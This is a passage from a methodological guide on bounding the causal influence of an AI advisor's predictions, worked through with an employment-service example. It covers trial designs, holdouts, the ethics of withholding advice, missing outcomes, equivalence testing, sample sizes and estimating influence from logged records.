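The procedure above assigns each jobseeker to one arm for all six months, which suits an outcome that takes months to appear. When an advisor sends a new tip every morning, the developer may also want to know which kinds of tip have an effect. Researchers use a *micro-randomised trial* to find out. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review, describes how such a trial repeatedly randomises each participant, often several times a day, to receive a message or not. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health programmes, gives the example of an app for people quitting smoking. After each short survey about the urge to smoke, the app sends a prompt with probability one half, unless the person is driving. The outcome is whether the person smokes in the next three hours.

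Each participant gets the message on some occasions and not on others, so researchers can compare people with themselves as well as with each other. The employment service could use this design to test whether a morning tip leads to an application that day. It could not use it to measure the whole advisor's effect on employment at six months, because nearly everyone would have received some tips and missed others. Yesterday's tip may also affect what a jobseeker does today. Researchers studying Wysa, a mental health app, plan to use both designs. According to the protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, they will first randomise people with chronic pain to versions with and without timely prompts for four weeks, to learn how often the prompts occur and whether people use them. A 12-week micro-randomised trial will follow.

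Both kinds of trial end, but the advisor and the job market keep changing. A *standing holdout* addresses this by withholding the advice from a small random group for as long as the advisor is in use. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that such a group emulates a clinical trial of the score and lets researchers track the score's effects across versions of the model.

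Researchers proposed holdouts mainly for retraining models. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A new model trained on those women would underestimate the risk for similar patients, who might then go without aspirin. Training it on women whose doctors never saw a score avoids the problem. Women who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute, so the holdout has to be deliberate. Likewise, the service cannot use jobseekers who ignored its advice as the withheld arm.

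A larger holdout produces a better model but leaves more people without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best holdout size keeps the combined loss from missing scores and model errors growing no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, the loss is about 100 times as large in a population 1,000 times as large, so the loss per person falls as the system spreads. Their calculation finds the best size for retraining the model, but bounding the model's influence may require a different size, depending on how tight the bound must be.

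The service should also decide how long each person stays in the holdout. Drawing a new random group each quarter spreads the burden and measures the effect of a few months without advice. Keeping the same people in the holdout for years would measure the accumulated effect but would be harder to justify.

### When withholding is defensible

Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, which medical researchers call *equipoise*. A system that performs well on its own may not help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with help from either a large language model (LLM) or, in the control group, any source they liked. On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified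 them in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. So as far as anyone knows before a trial, people who go without even a very capable job-search advisor might lose nothing.

Withholding advice is harder to justify once there is good reason to think that it works. Chislett and colleagues describe the conflict for a useful medical score. A doctor owes each patient the best available information, so withholding the score fails the people held out, but without a holdout the score may become less accurate for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that in many circumstances it is unethical *not* to use a holdout, since it confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to a small group. Their argument depends on the score being useful and on the underlying risks changing over time. It also requires accepting that some women will face a higher risk of pre-eclampsia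 for the benefit of others, and a purely numerical comparison of harms doesn't make that fair.

The employment service can justify withholding advice more easily than the hospital can. People in the withheld arm keep their counsellors and can enrol in any course, and if the advice turns out to be harmful, they avoid that harm. The service should still exempt advice that would be wrong to withhold from anyone, such as a warning that a vacancy is a scam, just as the smoking trial exempts drivers. Consent may not justify withholding such advice, since Chislett and colleagues think some risks could make a hold-out set unjustifiable even with willing volunteers. The assessor should also set a rule beforehand for stopping the trial if one arm does much worse.

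Asking for consent also raises a statistical problem. Chislett and colleagues note that British doctors do not need consent to use a prediction model, but that it may be ethically necessary to ask before withholding one, since withholding it serves other people's interests. They also warn that people who volunteer for a hold-out set are unlikely to be typical. If the service asked for volunteers to go without advice, it would be comparing those volunteers with everyone else. It can avoid the worst of this problem by asking people to accept random assignment, then randomising everyone who agrees. The arms are then comparable, although the result applies only to the kind of people who agree.

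Where complete withholding is unacceptable, the service has gentler options.

- It can delay the advice, so that the withheld arm receives it later. The delay must last until the outcome check, because once people have seen the advice at three months, their employment at six months no longer shows what would have happened without it.
- It can display the advice less prominently, for example behind a button. Nobody loses access, but some people will press the button, and the trial then compares more use with less.
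- It can leave the advisor open to everyone and send a random half of jobseekers an encouragement to try it. The trial then directly measures the effect of the encouragement, which may be small even if the advice has a large effect on the people who use it.

A trial could instead randomise whole job centres, which is most useful when one person's advice affects another's outcome. It also means counsellors don't have to treat neighbouring clients differently. But Chislett and colleagues warn of a "postcode lottery", and a few unusual centres could make the trial arms differ.

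### Other chatbots, ignored advice and resentment

A jobseeker in the withheld arm can ask another chatbot which course to take. If its answer resembles the logged advice, she has in effect received that advice, and the difference between the arms will understate the influence of such advice. Some people in the advised arm will ignore the advice, which also shrinks the difference. To detect both problems, the service should ask everyone the same questions about where they looked for help, and compare course enrolments with the logged recommendations.

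The *exposure gap* is the difference between the arms in the share of people who actually use such advice. Suppose that among those whom the advisor forecast to find work, 70% of the advised arm use the advice, while 30% of the withheld arm use similar advice from elsewhere. The exposure gap is 40 points. The average effect of 8 points must have come from the people whose use of advice depended on the draw, and they make up 40% of the group. Spread over them alone, it amounts to 20 points:

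effect of using the advice = average effect / exposure gap = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20.

Johnson and colleagues use a version of this formula in which the control group never sees the ad, so the denominator is the share of predicted viewers who saw it. That share was 99.9% in their trial, so the correction barely changed the estimate. For the job-search advisor, the correction multiplies the estimate by 2.5, and it relies on several assumptions.

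- The draw affects outcomes only by changing who uses such advice.
- Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, by ignoring the advice when they have it and seeking it elsewhere when they don't.
- Advice from elsewhere has the same effect as the advisor's own.
- The service measures use accurately, and in the same way in both arms.
- One person's advice does not change another person's outcome.

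Even if all of these hold, the 20 points apply only to people whose use of advice depended on the draw. People who would have consulted a chatbot either way might respond quite differently, and the trial doesn't measure their response. Dividing by the exposure gap also turns the interval of 4 to 12 points into one of about 9 to 31, which widens further once the assessor allows for error in the gap itself. With a gap of only 10 points, an interval that looks reassuring, such as −2 to 4 points, would become −20 to 40.

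The assessor should therefore report both figures. The undivided effect measures what happens when the service shows its advice to people who are free to look elsewhere. The divided effect measures how strongly such advice affects the people who use it because of the draw, and lets the assessor see when a small average effect is due to a small exposure gap.

Jobseekers may also react to the trial itself. One who learns that others are getting advice may feel cheated and search less, which would make the advice look more helpful than it is. Or she may try to prove she can manage without it, which would make it look less helpful. In either case the draw affects outcomes other than through the use of advice, so dividing by the exposure gap cannot correct the bias. Signs include complaints, a fall in logins just after people learn their assignment, and a withheld arm that fares differently from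 similar jobseekers before the trial. The service can reduce the problem by explaining at the start that it is introducing the advice in stages.

Another remedy is to give the group that gets no advice something else to do, as Luettgau and colleagues did with their conversations about hobbies. Participants then cannot easily tell which group is the control, but the trial compares the advice with an activity they would probably not have chosen. Johnson and colleagues make the same objection to advertising trials that show the control group charity ads. When a shoe company stops advertising, the space usually goes to other advertisers, including its rivals, so these trials compare the company's ads with the wrong alternative.

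### Missing outcomes

Some outcomes will be missing at the end of any trial. A jobseeker who has moved abroad, or whose tax number the service mistyped, has no payroll record, and a careless analyst will count her as out of work. The service should mark these outcomes as missing. The main warning sign is that one arm has more missing outcomes than the other, because the advice may then have affected who is missing as well as who is in work.

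The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, ran a trial of different ways to offer AI help, and more people dropped out of the groups with AI than the group without it. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups of British and American adults who made choices in imagined situations. The first had no AI, the second could click to consult a chatbot, the third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, and the fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, and many people gave up. Of those who started, 94% finished in the first group, 83% in the second, 70% in the third and 65% in the fourth. The people who finished were younger than those who left, less likely to be employed and more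 likely to have above-median incomes.

The most cautious treatment assumes the worst about everyone who is missing. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of the advised and withheld arms with a recorded outcome, and q₁ and q₀ the employment rates among those people. The average effect is highest if every missing person in the advised arm is in work and every missing person in the withheld arm is out of work. It is lowest if the reverse is true:

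highest = r₁q₁ + (1 − r₁) − r₀q₀

lowest = r₁q₁ − r₀q₀ − (1 − r₀).

The gap between them is the sum of the two missing shares, (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₀). Suppose the service cannot trace 5% of the advised arm and 10% of the withheld arm, and that the rates among the rest are still 62% and 54%. The average effect is then between 0.3 and 15.3 points. With 1,000 people in each arm, allowing for sampling error as before raises the upper limit to nearly 20 points. That is well above the estimate of 8 points, mostly because of missing records. In BIT's trial, with 6% missing from the group without AI and 30% from the group that had to consult it, the worst-case range for a difference in any yes/no answer would be 36 points wide.

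BIT used a less severe method, which the economist David Lee published in 2009. It removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until the response rates match. The analyst first removes those with the highest outcomes and then, in a second calculation, those with the lowest, which gives the two ends of a range. The method assumes that being in one group can only make people more likely to drop out. That seems reasonable when one group has to wait for a slow chatbot, though some people might have stayed because they enjoyed using it. Even with this method, BIT concluded that some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse.

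A safety case should give the worst-case range even if its main analysis relies on a less pessimistic assumption, because the difference between the two results shows how much of the bound depends on that assumption. Tracking down missing records usually takes less effort than arguing about them afterwards.

### Why "no difference found" is not a bound

A bound depends on how far the interval extends from zero, even when the interval includes zero, a result researchers often report as finding no difference.

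One of BIT's scenarios asked people to imagine that they had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and that a better one had since become available for free. People who had already paid £300 were 29 points more likely to keep their booking than people who had paid a £30 deposit, although neither payment was refundable. The effect of the money already spent was 13 points smaller among people who had to consult the chatbot (95% interval 5 to 21, calculated from BIT's standard errors). One unlucky result also had 22 points less effect on this group's choice of route to the airport (interval 14 to 30). In a choice between magazine subscriptions, however, the chatbot made people 20 points more susceptible to a useless option that made the expensive one look attractive (interval 12 to 28).

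For people who only had the option of clicking to consult the chatbot, BIT found no significant difference in the hotel scenario. The estimate was a 7-point reduction, with an interval from a 15-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The data are therefore compatible with a larger influence than the 13 points that BIT counted as a finding. None of these intervals account for the dropouts.

The medical trial has the same problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. People using them chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, again no better than the control group. As a rough guide, if the 1,298 participants had been split into four equal groups and had each answered once, a comparison between two groups would have had a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points either way. Because control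 participants could use any source they liked, a small difference could also mean that the models influenced people about as much as a web search did.

Luettgau and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, provide much tighter estimates. They randomly assigned 2,302 people to nine conditions. Eight gave personal advice that varied in how safety-minded, concrete and personalised it was, and the ninth was the control, the conversation about hobbies. Just after the conversation, the people given personal advice scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the control group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The later interval limits the average effect only relative to chatting about hobbies, and only for a system that filtered potentially harmful advice out of its replies. It's also hard to judge whether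 a drop of 0.07 would matter, because the score combines many questionnaires and has no natural unit.

Reported advice-following differed by only 16 points between the two groups, and dividing the interval by that gap would widen it to about −0.43 to 0.25. The division isn't strictly valid, since advice about hobbies differs from advice about a marriage, but it shows that a small average difference may be weak evidence about the people who act on advice.

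In the same trial, between 6% and 8% of people in each condition moved from below to above a standard threshold for depression or anxiety, with no detectable difference between conditions. About 5% of participants did not return for the follow-up, and the researchers left them out, assuming that their absence was unrelated to their answers. That may well be right, since dropout was similar in every condition. But under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, the range for the difference between conditions would be about 10 points wide, which is more than the share of people who crossed the threshold.

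To claim a bound, the assessor must name a limit before the trial and then check that the entire interval lies within it. Suppose the limit is 5 points in either direction. A small trial with an estimated effect of 1 point and an interval of −6 to 8 fails, even though it found no significant difference. A large trial with an estimated effect of 3 points and an interval of 2 to 4 passes, even though it found a clear influence.

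## Working out how many people a bound requires

A trial supports a bound only if its whole confidence interval lies within the limit, and the width of that interval depends mainly on how many people take part. An assessor who sets a limit must therefore also work out how many people the trial needs. The best-known calculations give the number needed to *detect* an influence, but showing that an influence is small requires a separate calculation. A trial with too few people may neither detect an influence nor show that it is small.

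### Detecting an influence

*Actions Have Consequences* (Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl, Utrecht University, July 2026) also calculates how many people its method needs. The method gives people randomly drawn predictions and compares their outcomes with a chi-squared test. Researchers can use it while collecting data, before they train or deploy a model. Withholding advice requires the same calculation and is usually easier to defend, because an employment service that gave random predictions would have to tell some well-qualified jobseekers that they will not find work.

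Suppose 4,800 jobseekers are in each arm, and 2,496 of the advised arm (52%) and 2,400 of the withheld arm (50%) find work. (All figures for the service are still illustrative.) If the advice made no difference, we would expect about 2,448 in each arm to find work and 2,352 not to. All four observed counts are 48 away from these expected counts. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

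48²/2448 + 48²/2448 + 48²/2352 + 48²/2352 = 3.84.

When advice has no effect, this total exceeds 3.841 by chance in 5% of trials, so researchers using a 5% test count any higher total as a detection.

Gower-Winter and Krempl run the calculation backwards to find how many people would bring the total to 3.841. If α₀ and α₁ are the shares of the two groups with the outcome, the number per group is

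N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

For rates of 50% and 52%, the formula gives about 4,800 people per arm. It divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Rates of 50% and 51% therefore require about 19,200.

For any given number of participants, some pairs of rates are too close to tell apart. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these pairs *regions of indistinguishability*. With a base rate of 50%, the region covers effects smaller than about 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 people per arm, and smaller than about 1.4 points with 10,000. They conclude that where influence is subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect its influence.

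These regions are larger than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that a trial will produce exactly the expected counts. In practice, a true effect of 2 points will look larger than 2 points in about half of trials and smaller in the rest. With 4,800 people per arm, the test detects the effect only when it looks larger. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so the formula gives the sample size for a power of only about 50%.

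Researchers more often plan for 80%. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula, which for a 5% test and 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For rates of 50% and 52%, the answer is about 9,800 people per arm, roughly twice as many as before.

The test also compares only overall rates, a weakness that a larger trial does not remove. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect everyone in the same way. They acknowledge that without this assumption, their method can show that predictions influence outcomes but cannot show that predictions have no influence, since opposite effects can cancel out.

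### A test on shopping recommendations

Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) had released the records in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* for research on recommendation systems. For some visits, the site had chosen its recommendations at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated an item's position on the page, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. An item's position is not a forecast, so this test checks the statistical method but gives little evidence about how people respond to predictions.

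In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller random samples to see how often the test would detect the effect in the men's section. It detected the effect in 9.4% of samples of 10,000 data points and in 52.3% of samples of 100,000.

The effect is hard to detect because it is small and clicks are rare. Saito and colleagues report a click rate of 0.51% for randomly chosen men's items. (*Actions Have Consequences* gives about 0.05% for its version of the data, which may be a misplaced decimal point.) At a rate of 0.51%, the men's result corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 percentage points between the two positions. By the formula, even a 50% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 100,000 impressions per arm.

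Gower-Winter and Krempl also discarded most of the records without a click, so that clicks made up half of the data. With 1,000 samples, the detection rate rose from 5% to 23.4%. But at a click rate of 0.51%, a new trial would still need about 98,000 impressions to collect the 500 clicks in such a sample.

False alarms were measured on the women's data, assuming that position had no effect there. A p-value of 0.87 does not establish that, but the size of the dataset makes a large effect implausible. If a third of the 864,585 randomised impressions fell in each position, the 95% interval would extend only about 0.04 percentage points either side of an estimate close to zero. For a safety case, this interval is more useful than the p-value.

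### Showing that an influence is small

*Equivalence testing* is the standard way to show that a difference is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, use heart rates as an example and treat differences of up to 3 beats per minute as negligible. In one example, two small groups do not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data can't rule out a difference of more than 3 beats, so the result is inconclusive. In another, a larger study finds a statistically significant difference and shows that it is below 3 beats.

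The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. For a limit of m in either direction, the assessor tests whether the data rule out an effect of +m or more, and separately whether they rule out −m or less. The assessor can claim the bound only if both tests succeed. With 5% tests, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough because the true effect can't be both too high and too low, so at most one of the tests can wrongly succeed.

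To find the number of people required, suppose that half of jobseekers find work with or without the advice, and that each arm has n people. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = √(0.5/n).

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. To pass, the estimate must therefore be within m − 1.645 SE of zero. If the true effect is zero, the estimate falls within 1.282 SE of zero in 80% of trials. For 80% power, these two distances must be equal:

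m − 1.645 SE = 1.282 SE, so m = 2.927 SE and n = 0.5 × 2.927²/m².

A 2-point bound therefore requires about 10,700 people per arm. A half-point bound requires 16 times as many, or about 171,000. The next table shows the number required for each claim.

| Illustrative claim (50% base rate, 5% tests, 80% power) | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Effect within 2 points either way, true effect zero | 10,700 |
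| Effect within half a point either way, true effect zero | 171,000 |
| Effect within 2 points either way, true effect 1 point | 30,900 |
| Employment falls by less than 2 points, true effect zero | 7,700 |
| Effect of *using* the advice within 2 points, exposure gap 40 points | 66,900 |

The third row shows why planning for an effect of exactly zero is risky. If the advisor moves employment by 1 point, only 1 point remains between the true effect and the limit, and the trial needs almost three times as many people. If the true effect is 2 points or more, the claim is false and no sample size can properly support it. The trial in the fourth row needs fewer people because a limit on harm requires only one of the two tests. It still limits only the average effect, not the share of people whose outcomes change.

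A trial can also be too small to support the bound whatever it finds. With fewer than about 3,400 people per arm, the 90% interval extends more than 2 points on either side of the estimate, so it would not fit within a 2-point limit even if both arms had identical employment rates. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, found this problem when they checked whether published studies of medical AI had enough patients to show that a model works equally well for different groups. One study of a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return included 4,230 patients. That was ample for comparing the share of recurrences the model caught, but gave essentially no power to show that the share it missed was equivalent across groups. The two shares add up to 100%, but Watson and colleagues compared groups by ratio,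 and the model missed so few cases that a small difference in percentage points could be a large ratio.

Watson and colleagues say that assessors should normally choose the limit first and then find enough people, though they also show how to calculate the limit that existing data can support. Tomek and colleagues advise starting from the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If the service advises 100,000 jobseekers a year, a 2-percentage-point fall in employment means 2,000 more people out of work, and a half-point fall means 500. The service has to decide which of these it could accept before it knows what the trial will cost.

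### Withholding advice from only a few people

Equal arms require the fewest people in total, but a service that believes its advice is useful may want to withhold it from only 5% of jobseekers. If N is the total number of people, the standard error is then

SE = √(0.25/(0.05N) + 0.25/(0.95N)).

Most of the uncertainty now comes from the small withheld arm. For the same 2-point bound, the service needs about 113,000 people in all, compared with about 21,400 for equal arms. But only about 5,600 people go without advice, instead of 10,700.

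Adding people to the advised arm so that fewer are needed in the withheld arm is often worthwhile for an advisor that already has many users, since the extra people would have received the advice anyway. But even with an unlimited number of advised people, the service would have to withhold advice from about 5,350 people to support a 2-point bound. A small pilot with a 5% holdout therefore cannot support one, although a national service might within a year.

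### Rare and severe harms

When an outcome is rare, a trial can seem to need fewer people than it does. If 1% of jobseekers lose their home, showing that the advice changes that rate by no more than 2 percentage points either way requires only about 420 people per arm. But that limit would still allow the advice to triple the number of people who lose their home.

The same problem can arise in medicine. *Safety and validity of extracorporeal fenestration and in situ fenestration* describes a trial of two surgical techniques for disease of the aorta, the body's main artery. Its planners expected 3.8% of patients to die within 30 days with either technique and set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points, so they needed 77 patients per group. With that margin, a 30-day death rate of 13% would still count as equivalent to one of 3.8%.

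A limit for a rare harm should therefore be small compared with the harm's usual rate. If the service allows the rate to rise or fall by at most a quarter, it needs the following numbers of people.

| Usual rate of the outcome (illustrative) | Limit in percentage points | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 270 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 27,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 274,000 |

If the outcome is ten times rarer, the trial needs about ten times as many people to observe a similar number of events. Watson and colleagues report a similar pattern for *sensitivity*, the share of people with a condition whom a model correctly flags. To show that sensitivity is equivalent in two groups, a study needs about 600 patients if half of them have the condition and about 30,700 if only 1% do. In both cases, about 300 patients have the condition, and the study recruits the others only to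 find those 300.

If the true rate of severe harm is q, the chance that a trial of n people records none is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so when a trial records no severe harm, the "rule of three" takes 3/n as the upper limit on q with 95% confidence. For example, if none of 3,000 advised jobseekers lose their home, the rate of home loss among such people is probably no more than 1 in 1,000.

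But this is a limit on how often advised people lose their home for any reason. It does not separate the losses caused by the advice from those that would have happened anyway, or count the losses the advice prevented. If 1 in 1,000 people would have lost their home without the advice, seeing no losses among 3,000 advised people could mean that the advice protected them. It could also be luck, since there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the advice had no effect. The losses caused by the advice can't exceed all losses, so 3/n is also an upper limit on them. But the rule applies only if nobody in the trial loses their home, and in a large enough trial somebody will, whatever the advisor does.

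*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to develop liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group that had not received it.

Even with a comparison group, an estimate based on a few events is very uncertain. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people in each arm, and ten people in each arm lose their home. The estimated effect is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 per 1,000 people. The advice could therefore have raised the rate by enough to account for seven of the ten losses in the advised arm.

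A study can also count zero harms because it did not look for them carefully enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study searched for harm, how many patients it followed and for how long. For example, the employment service's payroll records would not show that someone had lost their home, however many jobseekers the service followed.

### Bounds for subgroups

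A bound for all jobseekers may not hold for those over 60. If they make up a tenth of jobseekers and the advice affects nobody else, an average effect of 2 points means an effect of 20 points on them. A trial with 10,700 people in each arm would include only about 1,070 people over 60 per arm. With 80% power, it could bound the effect on them only to within about 6.3 points. To show that the effect on this group is within 2 points, the service would need either about 107,000 jobseekers per arm or a trial that recruited a larger share of people over 60.

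The usable sample from a group can be much smaller than the group itself when the outcome concerns only some of its members. One lung cancer study that Watson and colleagues examined had 1,465 patients, of whom 6.1%, or about 89, had Asian ancestry. If a quarter of those 89 had the mutation that the AI model was meant to detect, only about 22 could contribute to an estimate of its sensitivity. The study therefore had little power to show that the model's sensitivity was equivalent for patients of Asian and European ancestry.

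*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to age groups and to each sex, but n must then be the number of people in that group. If nobody loses their home among 10,000 advised jobseekers, including 300 over 60, the limit is 0.03% overall but 1% for those over 60.

Showing that two groups respond alike takes even more people. If each group contains half the jobseekers, each group's estimated effect has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two effects has four times the variance of the overall estimate. The service would therefore need about four times as many people, or 43,000 per arm, to show that the two effects differ by less than 2 points.

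### Several outcomes at once

A safety case will usually cover several outcomes, such as employment, pay, debt and the choice of course provider. The right correction for testing several outcomes depends on what the assessor plans to conclude. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a new feature. Spotify requires at least one "success" metric to improve and every "guardrail" metric to stay within a set limit. For example, a feature meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse or if the experiment fails a validity check, such as whether the two groups are the expected sizes.

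If approval requires every outcome to pass, each can be tested at the usual 5% level. Suppose the advisor's influence on debt exceeds the limit. The debt test has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, and also requiring employment and pay to pass can only lower the chance of a mistaken approval.

Requiring an advisor to pass on every outcome lowers power, because a safe advisor has more chances to fail. If each outcome has an 80% chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, two will both pass 64% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten guardrails, the chance of passing them all falls below 11%. To keep overall power at 80%, they divide the permitted 20% chance of failure among the outcomes. With ten outcomes, each may fail only 2% of the time, and the illustrative 2-point bound requires about 19,700 people per arm instead of 10,700.

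If the assessor instead measures ten outcomes and reports a bound for whichever ones pass, each test could produce a false claim. If the ten outcomes were independent and the true influence on each were exactly at the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed by mistake. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni method*, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of outcomes, giving 0.5% for each test here. The trial then needs about 18,600 people per arm for 80% power on each outcome. The same correction applies if an assessor tests ten subgroups and reports only the reassuring ones, and the correction must count every subgroup tested, including those left out of the safety case.

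## Estimating influence from records when advice cannot be withheld

Some employment services cannot withhold advice. The law may entitle every jobseeker to it, or the advisor may have run for years before anyone asked about its influence. An assessor who has only records must look for people who received different advice, or none, for reasons unrelated to their job prospects. For example, the advisor may have given similar jobseekers different forecasts, or some may have gone without advice during an outage or a gradual launch.

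### Predicting from predictions

*Predicting from predictions* means fitting a model of the outcome that takes the recorded prediction as an input, to learn what the prediction caused. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang worked out when this succeeds. Their causal diagram has three variables: a person's features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. One arrow runs from X to Ŷ because the advisor computes its prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y because features can also affect the outcome directly, as when experience helps people find work whatever the advisor tells them. The arrow from Ŷ to Y represents the performative influence, which is the prediction's effect on the outcome.

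The arrows missing from the diagram also represent assumptions: forecasts do not change people's features, one person's forecast does not affect another's outcome, and nothing outside X affects both the forecast and the outcome. The last assumption is a common weakness in studies of records, since a doctor may choose a treatment after noticing something that is not recorded. It is more plausible for an automated advisor because the service can log everything the advisor used.

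The quantity to estimate is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if the service *set* their forecast to ŷ. Without the "do", the expression would describe people who happened to receive that forecast. Most people with a 90% forecast find work, but mainly because the advisor gives such forecasts to people with good prospects.

The procedure has three steps.

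1. For each person, the service logs the features as the advisor read them, the forecast it showed and the eventual outcome.
2. The assessor fits a model h(x, ŷ) that predicts the outcome from the features and the forecast together, by making the average of (h(x, ŷ) − y)² as small as possible.
3. The assessor holds a person's features fixed, changes the forecast in the fitted model and reads off the change in the predicted outcome.

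Step 3 compares one forecast with another. If everyone in the records saw a forecast, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without one, so it does not replace the average effect from a trial. It is closer to performative power, because it concerns what the operator could change by altering the outputs.

An assessor cannot estimate influence without a log of the forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that predictions of outcomes from features alone become less accurate when the advisor is replaced. If each extra point of forecast adds α points to the outcome, the typical error caused by the replacement is α times the typical gap between the old and new forecasts. With α = 0.3 and forecasts that differ by 20 points, the predicted employment rates would be off by about 6 points.

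### When the forecast adds nothing to the features

Most predictors are deterministic, so people with identical features receive the same forecast. Suppose x is a work-history score between 0 and 1, and the illustrative advisor's forecast, ŷ, equals x. A jobseeker's true chance of finding work is 0.5x + 0.3ŷ. Since ŷ equals x for everyone in the records, the assessor sees only that the chance is 0.8x, and several ways of dividing the 0.8 between x and ŷ fit the records equally well.

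| Illustrative account | Chance of work if x = 0.5 and the forecast is 50% | Chance for the same person if the forecast is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True process: 0.5x + 0.3ŷ | 40% | 52% |
| No influence: 0.8x | 40% | 40% |
| Nothing but influence: 0.8ŷ | 40% | 72% |

The records contain only cases like those in the middle column, so the assessor cannot tell which account is correct. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that even unlimited data cannot identify the influence if the predictor is deterministic and the assessor makes no further assumptions.

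They also show that predicting from predictions can then do worse than ignoring the predictions. They used about 200,000 real census records from California, with features such as age, occupation and education, but generated the outcomes themselves. Each outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. They fitted models to data generated with one predictor, then tested them on data generated with a very different one, trained on randomly shuffled incomes.

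With a deterministic linear predictor, the fitted model attributed everything to the prediction, as in the last row of the table. When the predictor changed, the model's error was the whole gap between the new prediction and what the person's features implied, however weak the influence was. A model that ignored predictions was wrong by only α times that gap, so at α = 0.5, adding the prediction as an input doubled this part of the error. The original data would not have revealed the problem with the fitted model.

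### Separating the forecast from the features

The simplest remedy is random variation in the forecasts. People with the same features then have a real chance of receiving different forecasts, a condition called *overlap*, and comparing their outcomes works much like a trial. This works even if the service added the noise for another reason, such as protecting privacy. But researchers can use the records to estimate only the effects of forecasts that a person might actually have received. If the noise never exceeds 5 points, they cannot estimate the effect of raising a forecast by 20 points.

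In the census experiments, even slight noise was enough to recover the influence, but bounding it requires more noise. Suppose about half of 10,000 jobseekers find work, and each extra point in the forecast raises their chance by β points. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the estimate of β is roughly 0.5/(s × √10,000). With noise of 10 points (s = 0.1), this is 0.05. With noise of 2 points (s = 0.02), it is 0.25, so the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.3 would run from about −0.2 to 0.8.

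A deterministic predictor can also reveal its influence if it is more complex than the process that links features to outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is αx + βŷ and the predictor contains a squared term, ŷ = γx² + ξx. The assessor assumes that the features act in a straight line and fits α′x + β′ŷ. To match the data, the terms in x and in x² must both agree:

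α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ

β′γ = βγ.

If γ is above zero, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α, so the assessor recovers both effects. If γ is zero, the predictor is also a straight line, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the first has infinitely many solutions.

For the job-search advisor, let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and ŷ = 0.5x² + 0.5x. The share in work is then 0.65x + 0.15x². Under the assessor's assumption, the x² term can only have come from the forecast. Since the forecast contains 0.5x², its effect must be 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, which matches the true β.

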